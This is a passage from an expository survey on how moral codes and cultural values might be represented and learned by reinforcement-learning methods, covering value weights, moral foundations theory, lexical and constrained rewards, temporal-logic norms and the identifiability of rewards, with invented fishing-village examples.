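So the statement that a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability has no definite meaning until we know the units. The researchers warn that weights need careful interpretation for this reason. They also prove that a learned grounding $\hat G$ can replace the true one, $G$, for every possible set of weights if

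$$G(\tau) = b\,\hat G(\tau) + K .$$

$K$ may shift each value by a different constant, but $b$ must be the same positive number for every value. Scaling one value differently from the others breaks the guarantee.

Weights from different cultures can be compared directly only if the studies used the same units. For example, one study might report weights of 2 for time and 1 for fuel among drivers in one country, while another reports weights of 1 and 1 for drivers elsewhere. If the second study used a unit of time half as long and the same unit of fuel, the two groups have identical preferences. We can safely compare rates of exchange between concrete things, such as how many extra litres of fuel a driver would burn to save ten minutes.

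Fairness and loyalty have no standard units like litres or minutes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could rate trajectories on a numerical scale, which would make one point on the scale the unit. But groups may use the scale differently. If people in one culture use the whole range and people in another stay close to the middle, the fairness component will be smaller in the second culture. Its weight will then have to be larger to explain the same conduct, so the second culture will seem to care more about fairness.

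One remedy is to use a single grounding for everybody. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) treat a shared grounding as necessary for comparing groups with different weights in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, which extends the model to a society made up of such groups. Each person reports which of two trajectories they prefer overall and which better promotes each named value. The answers about a value show how well a proposed grounding fits that person's understanding of it. The researchers call this fit *coherence* and measure it by how often the grounding and the person rank a pair the same way.

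They expect near-consensus about what values mean within a society, and cite medicine as an example. The same group acknowledged in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) that this may not be true of multicultural societies. Fairness can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of work to another. The assumption is therefore weakest in comparisons between cultures, where it's needed most. High coherence would support the assumption but not prove it, because coherence concerns only the order of the options. Two cultures could rank every pair in the same order and still disagree about how much better one option is than another.

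### MORAL: one component per demonstrator

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) used no value labels in an earlier design, *MORAL*. They learned a separate reward function from each of several demonstrators, then asked questions to find out how to weight the functions. Each component of their vector represents what one demonstrator seems to be pursuing.

MORAL learns each component through a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which two programs compete. One imitates the demonstrator while the other tries to distinguish the imitation from the original, and this competition produces the reward function. MORAL then starts with a range of possible weights and trains an agent on their average. An expert compares two of the agent's trajectories and chooses the better one. Each choice makes some weights more plausible and others less so. To save the expert's time, MORAL looks for pairs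 where either choice would rule out many of the remaining weights.

Peschl and colleagues also worked out what the weights mean for the agent's conduct. If $p_i$ is the distribution of trajectories under demonstrator $i$'s learned reward, the agent's best policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_i),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The agent's behaviour is thus a compromise between the demonstrators, and a larger weight pulls it closer to one of them.

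Their first test, *Emergency*, gives an agent 75 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The researchers wrote a reward for time spent at the extinguisher, and MORAL learned a reward for helping from 50 demonstrations by a program that rescued as many people as it could. A simulated expert preferred whichever trajectory rescued more people and broke ties by time at the extinguisher. After 25 answers from this expert, the agent rescued 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. After 1,000 answers, a rival method that learned a single reward from comparisons rescued 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the rival had neither the demonstrations nor the ready-made reward.

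The second test, *Delivery*, uses a 16 × 16 grid and 50 steps. The agent can deliver packages, help people or clean dirty tiles, and it breaks any vase it steps on. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. The researchers varied the proportions of delivering, helping and cleaning that the simulated expert wanted. With 25 answers from the expert each time, most agents came close to those proportions. Accuracy fell sharply when one answer in ten was random, which is a concern because real people's answers are rarely consistent.

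The vase experiment shows how components based on demonstrators differ from components based on values. Peschl and colleagues trained an agent on the two learned rewards alone, with an expert who always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because both rewards included vase avoidance and no choice of weights could remove it. This is reassuring if the norm is good. It also means that MORAL can't isolate a norm that all the demonstrators share or weight it separately, so the undisputed rules in a culture's moral code would be the hardest to identify.

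MORAL also rescales the components by dividing each learned reward by the size of the total that the corresponding imitator earns. This stops a reward with large numbers from dominating the questions, but the unit then depends on the setting and on how each demonstrator behaved, so weights learned in two cultures would still not be comparable. Programs produced all the demonstrations and answers in both tests, so we don't know how well the method would work with people.

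### Where the dimensions come from

A labelled vector needs a list of values, and psychology and anthropology offer several. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic human values. In 2004, Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory, according to which cultures build their moralities on a small set of shared intuitions. The theory began with five foundations. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) revised these to six and introduced a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) started instead from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. It identified seven ways of solving problems of cooperation and predicted that people everywhere would regard each as morally good.

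| Theory | Dimensions | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's basic values | Ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism | Questionnaires, including student samples from 20 countries in a 1992 study |
| Moral foundations theory (2023 version) | Six: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority, purity | Questionnaires in 25 populations |
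| Morality-as-cooperation | Seven: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness, property rights | Ethnographic records of 60 societies |

Schwartz's list covers what people want from life in general, and several of its ten values, such as hedonism and achievement, aren't specifically moral. Including them could help when the data are recordings of conduct, because people act on ambition and pleasure as well as duty. A model without those values would have to attribute their effects to the moral ones. An analyst could include all ten and treat only some as part of the moral code.

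The evidence for moral foundations theory has depended heavily on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. According to the scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, the original five-factor model failed to converge in a study of 27 countries. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reached the opposite conclusion with data from 30 societies. Both studies used a short form of the original questionnaire, so they can't disagree because one used a longer version.

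The MFQ-2 splits fairness into *equality*, the view that people should receive the same, and *proportionality*, the view that rewards should match contributions. In their main cross-cultural study, Atari and colleagues gave the items to 3,902 people in 19 countries. The correlation between the two kinds of fairness averaged only 0.21 and ranged from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. This is good evidence that a single "fairness" component would combine two different concerns.

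The researchers also checked whether the questions worked the same way in each country. For every item, they estimated how strongly the answer tracks the underlying foundation and how high people tend to answer at a given level of it. Psychologists accept comparisons between groups if no more than about a quarter of these estimates differ. The strength of the link was almost identical in every country. The typical level of the answers varied more, with 5.3% of the estimates differing for care, 24.6% for loyalty and 39.5% for purity. Country averages on purity are therefore unreliable. The most problematic item was about treating the human body like a temple.

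This makes one well-known cultural difference harder to interpret. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that purity and loyalty receive the least support in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic nations, and matter substantially more in countries such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. The difference in purity may well be real, but its size is uncertain. The samples also included only people educated enough to complete a survey online, a limitation the researchers acknowledged (PsyPost, 2024).

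Six may not be the final number of moral foundations. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, plan to recruit about 1,200 people and compare the six-factor model with a seven-factor one that separates loyalty to one's group from loyalty to one's country. They note that other researchers have explored liberty, honour and ownership as further foundations.

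Curry and colleagues object that moral foundations theory has no principled way to decide what belongs on its list. The list has no separate entry for helping relatives, returning favours, bravery or respecting property, and they consider "care" too general because people help relatives and trading partners for different reasons. They found that people regarded the seven cooperative behaviours as good wherever the ethnographic records included a moral judgment of them. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and equally often in every region of the world.

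That finding supports one assumption of the weighted model, that no weight is negative, but it doesn't show how large the weights are. A list derived from cooperation may also miss rules that have little to do with it. Atari and colleagues cite research on Brahmins in India, who considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. This rule fits easily under purity, which Curry and colleagues leave out because nobody has explained how it relates to cooperation. A program that used their list would have to treat the son's restraint as respect or family loyalty, or fail to explain it.

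None of the three theories grounds its values in specific acts. A questionnaire measures how strongly people endorse care or loyalty in general, but not how much loyalty an act in a particular kitchen or workplace expresses. Passing an onion to the other chef could count as benevolence for Schwartz and as care in moral foundations theory. Curry and colleagues might call it reciprocity if the other chef had helped first. The recordings of the cooking game are consistent with all three descriptions.

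### Asking people, or letting a program find the features

The list could also come from the people concerned. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe several methods, including participatory design, software-supported conversations with stakeholders, and programs that classify the values expressed in text. In healthcare, researchers have used user studies to assess how far decisions promote four established principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Such methods can reveal concerns that a general theory lacks, but they take a lot of human effort, and people may list the values they admire rather than the ones that guide what they do.

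Neural networks can reduce this work by combining raw inputs into features that nobody specified. But they can't recover information that the inputs leave out, such as the partner's call for help in the cooking game, and the features they form have no names. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* reports that its learned groundings were difficult to interpret even with labels supplied in advance.

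A program could also look for components that many people share. It would learn a scalar reward for each person and arrange the results in a table $R$, with a row for each person and a column for each situation. It would then look for a small set of components $F$ and weights $W$ such that

$$R \approx WF .$$

Unfortunately, for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$WF = (WM)(M^{-1}F),$$

so a different set of components with different weights fits the table equally well. One solution might separate care from loyalty, while another mixes half of each into both components. Requiring the weights to be non-negative rules out some solutions but usually leaves many. Psychologists face the same problem when they analyse questionnaires. Atari and colleagues wrote items for six foundations and then extracted six factors, so their theory guided the choice, though the data could have contradicted it.

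Large language models could help with both tasks. Given a description of a setting, a model could suggest features that a designer might overlook, such as whether the partner has just asked for help. This is fairly safe, because the analyst can check whether a suggested feature improves predictions of conduct that the program hasn't seen. Using a language model to decide which value an act promotes is riskier. Much of its training text about a culture may come from outsiders, so its labels may reflect their understanding of fairness or respect. Members of the culture would need to label a sample of the same acts independently, so that the analyst could see where the two sets of labels differ.

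### What a recovered code might look like

Suppose an analyst has recovered a five-part code for two fishing villages, P and Q. Both the code and the villages are invented. Ana has caught seven fish and Ben three, and a hungry stranger from another village needs two fish for a meal. They consider three options:

- an equal split, with five fish each
- a split by catch, with seven for Ana and three for Ben, as the village elder has ruled
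- a gift of two fish to the stranger, with four each for Ana and Ben

The grounding specifies what counts towards each value and in what unit:

| Value and its grounding | Equal split | Split by catch | Gift | Weight in P | Weight in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care: +1 for each hungry person fed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Equality: −1 for each fish of difference between Ana's and Ben's shares | 0 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
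| Proportionality: −1 for each fish by which a share differs from that person's catch | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Loyalty: −1 for each fish that leaves the village | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Authority: +1 for following the elder's ruling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total in P** | −2 | −3 | −1 | | |
| **Total in Q** | −4 | −1 | −3 | | |

The best option is the gift in P and the split by catch in Q. The villages care equally about hungry strangers and differ only in how they weigh equality against proportionality. A scalar reward would contain only the totals in the last two rows, and from those we might conclude that people in Q are less generous. The vector also lets us predict choices in other circumstances. If Ana and Ben had caught four fish each and found two more on the beach, giving those two away would no longer conflict with proportionality, and both villages might do it.

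The weights are comparable here because both villages use the same groundings and the units are fish, meals and rulings. A different list of values could make the same conduct look quite different. If the analyst had included a single "fairness" component, defined as equal shares, Q would appear to care little about fairness, even though its members care about a different kind of fairness. The table also leaves out Ana's appetite. If she keeps seven fish because she is hungry, a program limited to these five values will probably put too much weight on proportionality.

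The weights in the table also determine how much of one value makes up for a loss in another. In P, feeding one hungry person is worth as much as keeping three fish in the village, and a big enough gain in equality can outweigh the elder's ruling. A villager who believes the ruling settles the matter would reject any weight in the authority row, however large.

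## Duties and prohibitions

Many moral rules specify which acts to do, avoid or postpone, but not how much anything is worth. Examples are "never strike a child", "do it only if you promised" and "feed the elders before yourself". Many people who hold such rules believe that no benefit could justify breaking them.

### The price of a violation

Suppose the fishing village P forbids anyone to enter a certain lagoon. Boats catch more fish near it but may drift in by accident. A crew has three places to fish. Each meal they catch counts 1, and entering the lagoon incurs a fixed penalty:

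| Place | Chance of entering the lagoon | Meals | Total, penalty 50 | Total, penalty 100 | Total, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Near the lagoon | 1% | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 0 |
| In the lagoon | 100% | 60 | 10 | −40 | −940 |

If the penalty is 50, the crew should fish in the lagoon. If it is between about 51 and 800, they should fish near the lagoon, and if it is larger, in the open sea. A penalty of 1,000 therefore has the same effect here as an absolute prohibition. But entering would become the best choice again if a shoal in the lagoon offered more than 1,002 meals, and a large enough catch would outweigh any other finite penalty too.

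Adding up weighted scores works for things that people do trade off. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe a self-driving car whose owner gives weights of 0.1 to speed, 0.5 to saving money and 0.4 to comfort. At a speed bump, braking has a weighted total of 1 and accelerating has a total of 0, so the car brakes. If accelerating scored more than 15 for speed, instead of 5, the car would accelerate. Few people would mind that, but people would mind if the third value were a pedestrian's safety instead of the passenger's comfort.

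A *lexical order* ranks the options by the chance of entering the lagoon and uses meals only to break ties, so the crew goes to the open sea however large the shoal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains how such an order conflicts with *continuity*, an axiom of the standard theory of rational choice. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People who refuse any chance of entering the lagoon, for any number of meals, violate this axiom. Hausner proved in 1954 that if their preferences satisfy the other axioms, a list of numbers compared in order can still represent them. Shakerinava and colleagues extended the proof to sequences of decisions. If there is a single "infinitely bad" outcome, and past events don't affect preferences about the future, two numbers are enough: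 the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the expected reward if one avoids it.

But a lexical order can make a prohibition unworkable. If even fishing in the open sea carried a one-in-a-million chance of drifting into the lagoon, the crew would have to stay ashore and go hungry. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexical orders suit only goals that people can't trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon.

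Under a *hard constraint*, an agent maximises its reward within a set limit. If the village tolerates a 2% chance of entering the lagoon, the crew fishes near it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly argues that one number can combine several of an animal's drives, but can't capture a goal such as gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget.

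Constraints can violate the axiom of *independence*, according to which adding the same alternative to both sides of a comparison shouldn't reverse it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an abstract example. In the village's case, suppose a fourth place offers 20 meals with a 3% chance of entering the lagoon. This exceeds the limit, so the open sea is better. But if the crew tosses a coin and goes out only if it lands heads, the overall chance of entering the lagoon falls to 1.5%. The fourth place is then acceptable, and it is better than the open sea because it offers ten expected meals against one. Yet the trip itself is just as risky as before. The village could apply the limit to each trip separately, but then a hundred trips might carry a large total risk.

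### Treating like cases alike

Some rules apply to combinations of acts. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked whether such a reward can always make a chosen set of policies optimal and every other policy worse. In one of their counterexamples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, so it may go north everywhere or east everywhere. If the state contains only the agent's position, no Markov reward can express this task.

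A small moral example shows why. A village elder hears Ana's request in the morning and Ben's identical request in the afternoon. The village expects him to treat like cases alike, so he may grant both or refuse both. Let $m_G$ and $m_R$ be the rewards for granting and refusing in the morning, and $a_G$ and $a_R$ the rewards in the afternoon. If both consistent policies are optimal, they earn the same maximum, $M$:

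$$m_G + a_G = m_R + a_R = M .$$

The two inconsistent policies use the same four rewards, so their totals add up to the same amount:

$$(m_G + a_R) + (m_R + a_G) = 2M .$$

Neither total can exceed the maximum, so both must equal $M$. Any Markov reward that makes both consistent policies optimal therefore makes favouring Ana or favouring Ben equally optimal. Requiring only that the consistent policies score higher than the inconsistent ones doesn't help, because two totals can't both be larger than two others with the same sum.

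Abel and colleagues proved that, in some environments, no Markov reward function can express certain tasks, whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. Their theorem assumes a finite environment and deterministic policies, and it judges a policy by its expected total reward from the starting state. It doesn't show that most moral rules are inexpressible. They also designed an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if one exists and reports when none does. They ran it on random sets of policies in small environments, and in nearly every condition some of the sets were inexpressible. This result is weak evidence about moral codes, because people have reasons to make those learnable.

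They also show that a task may be expressible by a reward in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both. This result matters more for applying a moral code in a new place, because an analyst who recovers a reward in one village can't assume that it will express the same rule in another, even if the rule hasn't changed.

### More components, and minimums for each

We can express the elder's rule with a vector reward and a minimum total for each component. The first component is +1 for granting Ana's request and −1 for granting Ben's, and the second has the opposite signs. Both totals must be at least 0. Granting both requests or refusing both scores (0, 0). Granting only Ana's scores (1, −1) and fails the second minimum.

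Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that this approach can separate any group of acceptable deterministic policies from any group of unacceptable ones, as long as no policy in one group takes each action in each state as often as a policy in the other. The approach needs at most one reward component for each unacceptable policy, but that could still be a great many.

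The guarantee doesn't cover policies that involve chance. Suppose the elder tosses a separate coin for each request. His expected score is (0, 0), so he passes, although half the time he will grant one request and refuse the other. Extra components wouldn't make him fail, because the method uses only the average frequency of each action. His averages are the same as those of someone who grants both requests half the time and refuses both the other half.

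The minimums are essential because combining the rewards with fixed weights produces a single scalar reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a converse in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. Lexical orders, constraints and the rule "make the worst-off as well off as possible" therefore can't be reduced to one Markov reward, except in special cases such as a constraint that every policy satisfies.

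The weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose two families can either give the whole catch to one of them, which provides ten meals, or share it equally and get four meals each, because dividing the fish wastes some. With weights $w$ and $1 - w$ on the families, the better of the two lopsided divisions scores at least 5, while the equal one scores 4. No weights select the equal division, but a rule that favours the worse-off family does.

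Skalse and Abate's result depends on a demanding definition of success. The reward must use the same states and discount factor as the original problem and rank every pair of policies correctly, including the bad ones. They point out that a suitable Markov reward always exists if the goal is only to make one particular deterministic policy optimal, and that policy depends only on the current state. So inverse reinforcement learning might reproduce what people do in a familiar setting even if their code is lexical. The difference between the learned reward and the code would appear only when circumstances changed or when someone had to choose between two second-best options.

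Skalse and Abate also studied *modal* tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", and a moral counterpart is "never promise so much that you couldn't repay it". An ordinary reward can express such a task in any one known environment, because a designer can work out which states leave repayment possible and penalise the rest. But no ordinary reward expresses the task in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. Franzmeyer and colleagues used a measure of what is possible in their work on altruism, where they rewarded agents for enabling others to reach more situations.

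### Promises, turns and gratitude

Many everyday duties depend on the past. Ben's duty to give Ana a fish may depend on whether he promised her one, whose turn it is, or whether she helped him last week. If the state includes only who has fish today, a Markov reward for giving her the fish must be the same in all these cases.

Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a delivery company with two customers. The company wants to maximise the number of deliveries to whichever customer receives fewer. If a truck's choice depends only on its present situation, it always chooses the same customer and the other gets nothing. It can alternate between them if its choice also depends on its past deliveries.

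The usual remedy is to add the missing fact to the state. When two people take turns with a loaf, for example, the state can record who ate yesterday. For the elder, the state needs to record the morning's decision, so that a penalty for deciding differently in the afternoon becomes an ordinary Markov reward. For gratitude in the cooking game, the state would need to record whether the partner had helped in an earlier round, which Oliveira and colleagues left out.

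Each yes-or-no fact we add doubles the number of possible states. In a village of 20 people, each person might owe a promise to any of the 19 others, so there are 380 possible promises. Tracking which are outstanding multiplies the number of states by $2^{380}$, or more than $10^{114}$. No one could record more than a tiny fraction of those situations. We could reduce the problem by assuming that Ben's conduct towards Ana depends only on the promises between them, but that assumption is itself a claim about the village's morality, and it fails in some places, where a promise to one brother binds the whole family.

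### Can every moral view become a ranking of outcomes?

Philosophers have debated a more general version of this problem. *Consequentialism* is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. James Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore, in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), argued that we can restate other plausible moral views in the same form. The argument runs roughly as follows:

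1. A moral view determines which of the acts open to a person are permissible.
2. An outcome can include everything that is true after an act, including who did what and what they had promised.
3. We can therefore rank the outcomes of permissible acts above those of impermissible acts.
4. A person who always chooses an act with a top-ranked outcome will do exactly what the original view permits.

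Campbell Brown replied in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the conclusion is true only if "ranking" can mean almost anything. He argued that consequentialism must satisfy three conditions to have any content, each of which some moral views violate.

One condition is that everyone must share the same ranking. Suppose a code forbids Ana to break a promise even if this would stop Ben and Carl from breaking one each. In a shared ranking that counts broken promises, one broken promise is better than two, so Ana should break hers. Dreier solves this by giving each person their own ranking, in which their own broken promises count for more than other people's. An analyst could do this by using "I break a promise" as a feature, but Brown would not call the result consequentialist.

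Brown also requires that at least one act always be permissible. Some moral codes don't meet this requirement. Under such a code, if Ana has promised the same fish to two people, she may do wrong whatever she does. A ranking of a finite number of options always has at least one at the top, so it can't express this verdict. It can put the lesser wrong at the top, but that makes the option look blameless.

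The remaining condition is that the same ranking apply across different sets of options. The economist Amartya Sen described a polite guest who won't take the largest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when the only other one is medium, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one. No ranking of slices produces both choices. We can restore a ranking by treating "a medium slice when it is the largest" as a different outcome from "a medium slice when it isn't", but this has the same drawback as enlarging the state. If every difference in the situation creates a new outcome, the ranking can fit any conduct but predicts nothing about situations we haven't seen.

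We can still use rankings to describe people's verdicts despite Brown's objections. The objections show that we learn little from being able to do so, since almost any set of verdicts can be described this way. Even a well-behaved ranking of outcomes isn't yet a Markov reward, which must also assign numbers to individual steps and add them up.

### Values that can't be compared

In a ranking, any two options are either equally good or one is better than the other. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some pairs of options fit neither case, and called them *incommensurable*. Suppose Ana could spend the year caring for her father or teaching the village's children, and she thinks neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Yet adding a few fish to the teacher's pay doesn't make teaching better than caring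 for her father, even though teaching with the fish is better than teaching without them.

A single number can't represent this, because if caring and teaching have equal rewards and the fish raise the reward of teaching, then teaching with the fish must beat caring. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), proposed that the two options may be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On her view we can compare them, but not as more or less on one scale. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they discuss *completeness*, the axiom that in every pair, one option is at least as good as the other. They cite Chang's work on justice and mercy, and note that other versions of the theory drop the axiom.

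This disagreement could show up in people's choices. Suppose 95% of villagers prefer teaching with the fish to teaching without them, which gives the fish a reward of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If villagers are evenly divided between caring and teaching without the fish, the exponential model predicts that 95% will prefer teaching with the fish to caring. If they are still evenly divided when the fish are added, a model with a single reward and a fixed level of randomness is wrong. That result wouldn't prove Raz right, because people may choose more randomly when a comparison is hard. To allow for incommensurability, an analyst could keep a range of weights instead of one set, and call an option better only if it has the higher reward under all of them.

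### Writing norms as formulas

If rewards fit duties badly, a program could learn the duties directly, which Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz call *norm inference* in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (2018). They argue that standard inverse reinforcement learning produces a Markov reward, for which the best policy needs only the current state. Some norms require different acts in the same state because of what happened earlier, so the method can't learn to follow them. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), Kasenberg and Scheutz add that rewards are hard to interpret and may not carry over to new environments.

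They write norms in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language with symbols for "always" (G), "at some point" (F), "next" (X) and "until" (U). It can express several of the rules discussed above:

- G ¬lagoon: never enter the lagoon
- ¬eat U elders_eat: don't eat until the elders eat
- G (promise → F deliver): if you ever make a promise, deliver at some point

To find a norm, the program searches through formulas and measures how badly the recorded behaviour violates each one. The *violation cost* is the smallest number of time steps one could delete to make the rest of the recording satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. Without that discount, if a fisherman entered the lagoon on two days out of 30, the violation cost of "never enter the lagoon" is 2. The program then subtracts the violation cost of random behaviour. If random sailing would enter the lagoon on 12 days,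 the difference is −10, which is good evidence that he is avoiding it. Neither he nor random sailing violates "never fly", so the difference is 0 and that formula gets no support. The program also prefers shorter formulas.

Under this measure, a violation is worse the longer it lasts, so a murder that takes one step counts for less than a week of rudeness. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that duration probably isn't what makes real violations bad, and say their method could use other measures.

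Kasenberg and colleagues tested their argument on a simulated care robot. At each step, a person gives consent to care with probability 0.1 or withdraws it with probability 0.1. The robot should give care exactly when the latest signal was consent. The state includes any signal given at the current step and whether the robot gave care in the previous step, but not the person's current wishes. In each of 500 trials, a program that knew the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. An agent trained on them by inverse reinforcement learning then chose the wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps in every trial, about as often as if it had chosen at random.

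However, this failure comes from the program's limited features, not from the missing memory. As long as the robot has obeyed so far, its previous action shows what the latest signal was. It can therefore comply perfectly by giving care when it sees consent, stopping when it sees a withdrawal, and otherwise repeating its last action. A Markov reward of 1 for each step that follows these instructions would make this the best policy. The program couldn't learn that reward because its only features were the six states, so the reward couldn't depend on the robot's action. Since the next state depends only on the robot's action and on random signals, a reward for states alone favours the same action everywhere. The robot would need a real memory if it sometimes made mistakes or did other jobs between signals, so the general argument still holds, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

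The comparison was also one-sided, because the researchers didn't report running norm inference on the consent task. They said finding such a complex formula would take a long time. They did test it on demonstrators maximising random rewards on a 4 × 4 grid. Over 50 trials, the norms it found often led to nearly as much reward as the demonstrators earned.

One objection is that a designer could add the person's current wishes to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that the designer would practically have to know the norm already to know which parts of the past to record. Recording everything would not work, because no one is ever in the same total history twice. Their own method translates each candidate formula into a small machine that stores only the parts of the past the formula depends on, and adds this machine's memory to the state. This also enlarges the state, but the program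 works out what to add. The method still relies on people to supply basic facts such as "consent given", just as inverse reinforcement learning relies on features.

Logic solves the problem of memory better than the problem of trade-offs. When norms conflict, Kasenberg and Scheutz give each one a weight and minimise the weighted sum of violations. They learn the weights from behaviour. With finite weights, enough violations of a minor norm can again outweigh one violation of a major norm.

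*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps reward separate from obligations and permissions. It describes a home-care robot that earns reward for finishing its tasks quickly, while a logic of obligation and permission governs how it does them. Under these rules, breakfast follows the shower on most days, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over her coffee. The designers supply the rules in this example, so it doesn't show that a program could learn them from a community.

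### Learning what people avoid

*Inverse constraint learning* is a middle way. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry introduced an influential version in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They assume we already know the reward people are pursuing, and look for states, actions or features that people avoid even when doing so earns them less of that reward.

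Suppose a model of fishermen who care only about their catch predicts that 40% of trips will enter the lagoon, but none of 50 recorded trips does. If we forbid the lagoon, the model spreads its probability over the remaining routes, so each recorded trip becomes 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as likely, and all 50 together become about 120 billion times as likely. The recorded trips also avoid a muddy bay, but the model expects only 1% of trips to enter it. Forbidding the bay makes the recordings just 1.65 times as likely, so there is little reason to think the village prohibits it. The program adds the constraint that most increases the likelihood of the recorded trips, recalculates, and stops when further constraints barely improve the fit.

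The method uses the evidence well because it tests whether people avoided something they had a reason to do. But under a strict prohibition, any visit to the lagoon has a probability of zero, so one rule-breaker is enough to exclude a rule that everyone else follows. Later versions allow for soft constraints. With demonstrations of only one task, a program can also fit the data by forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim et al., 2023) rules out many of these excessive prohibitions by using demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraints. None of these methods shows why people stay out of the lagoon, which they might think sacred or might avoid for fear of crocodiles.

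### The defence of reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, an idea called the *reward hypothesis*. Bowling and colleagues worked out when this is true. They started from preferences between possible histories and added a fifth axiom to completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Roughly, under this axiom, an event now may shrink the difference between two possible futures by a fixed factor but can't reverse which is better. They proved that all five axioms hold if and only if a Markov reward can represent the preferences, with a discount that may vary from one event to another.

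Defenders of reward can therefore ask which axiom a moral code should violate, and why. The elder's rule violates the fifth axiom, since granting Ben's request is better after one morning decision and worse after the other. Adding that decision to the state removes the violation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) similarly treats the result of Abel and colleagues as a limit on one way of writing down goals. Violations of continuity may be rarer than people's statements suggest, since someone who says that no benefit could justify risking a child's life will probably still drive a child to a party.

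These are good reasons to use a reward to predict conduct or to build a system that makes coherent choices, but weaker reasons to use one to describe the standards a culture accepts. Bowling and colleagues assume that people can express their goals rationally, and a moral code may not meet that condition. If villagers sincerely regard the lagoon as forbidden however large the catch, a reward with a penalty of 1,000 misdescribes their code, even if no catch is ever large enough to outweigh it.

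## Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Even if a reward function can express a village's moral code well enough, an analyst may be unable to find it, however long the recordings are. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data would single it out, and only *partially identifiable* if that data would still leave a set of reward functions that fit equally well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged this problem in 2000, in the paper that formally introduced IRL.

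The ambiguity does no harm for a given question if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proposed this test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The same ambiguity may therefore be harmless when we ask how often people in community A will share food next month, but serious when we ask whether they think sharing is good.

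If we assume that people always choose the best action, some trivial reward functions fit their behaviour without explaining it. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action ties for best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that we could also give a positive reward to whatever people do and zero to everything else.

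The exponential model, in which people choose better actions more often but not always, rules out a reward of zero for every action. That reward would predict that people in A share their food half the time, but they share it 30% of the time. The model still can't determine which level of reward counts as zero. Rewards of −0.85 for sharing and 0 for keeping predict the same behaviour as rewards of 9.15 and 10. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, as long as people's choices don't affect how many steps are rewarded. We therefore can't read a positive reward as moral approval or a negative one as disapproval.

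### Is it good to keep a promise, or wrong to break one?

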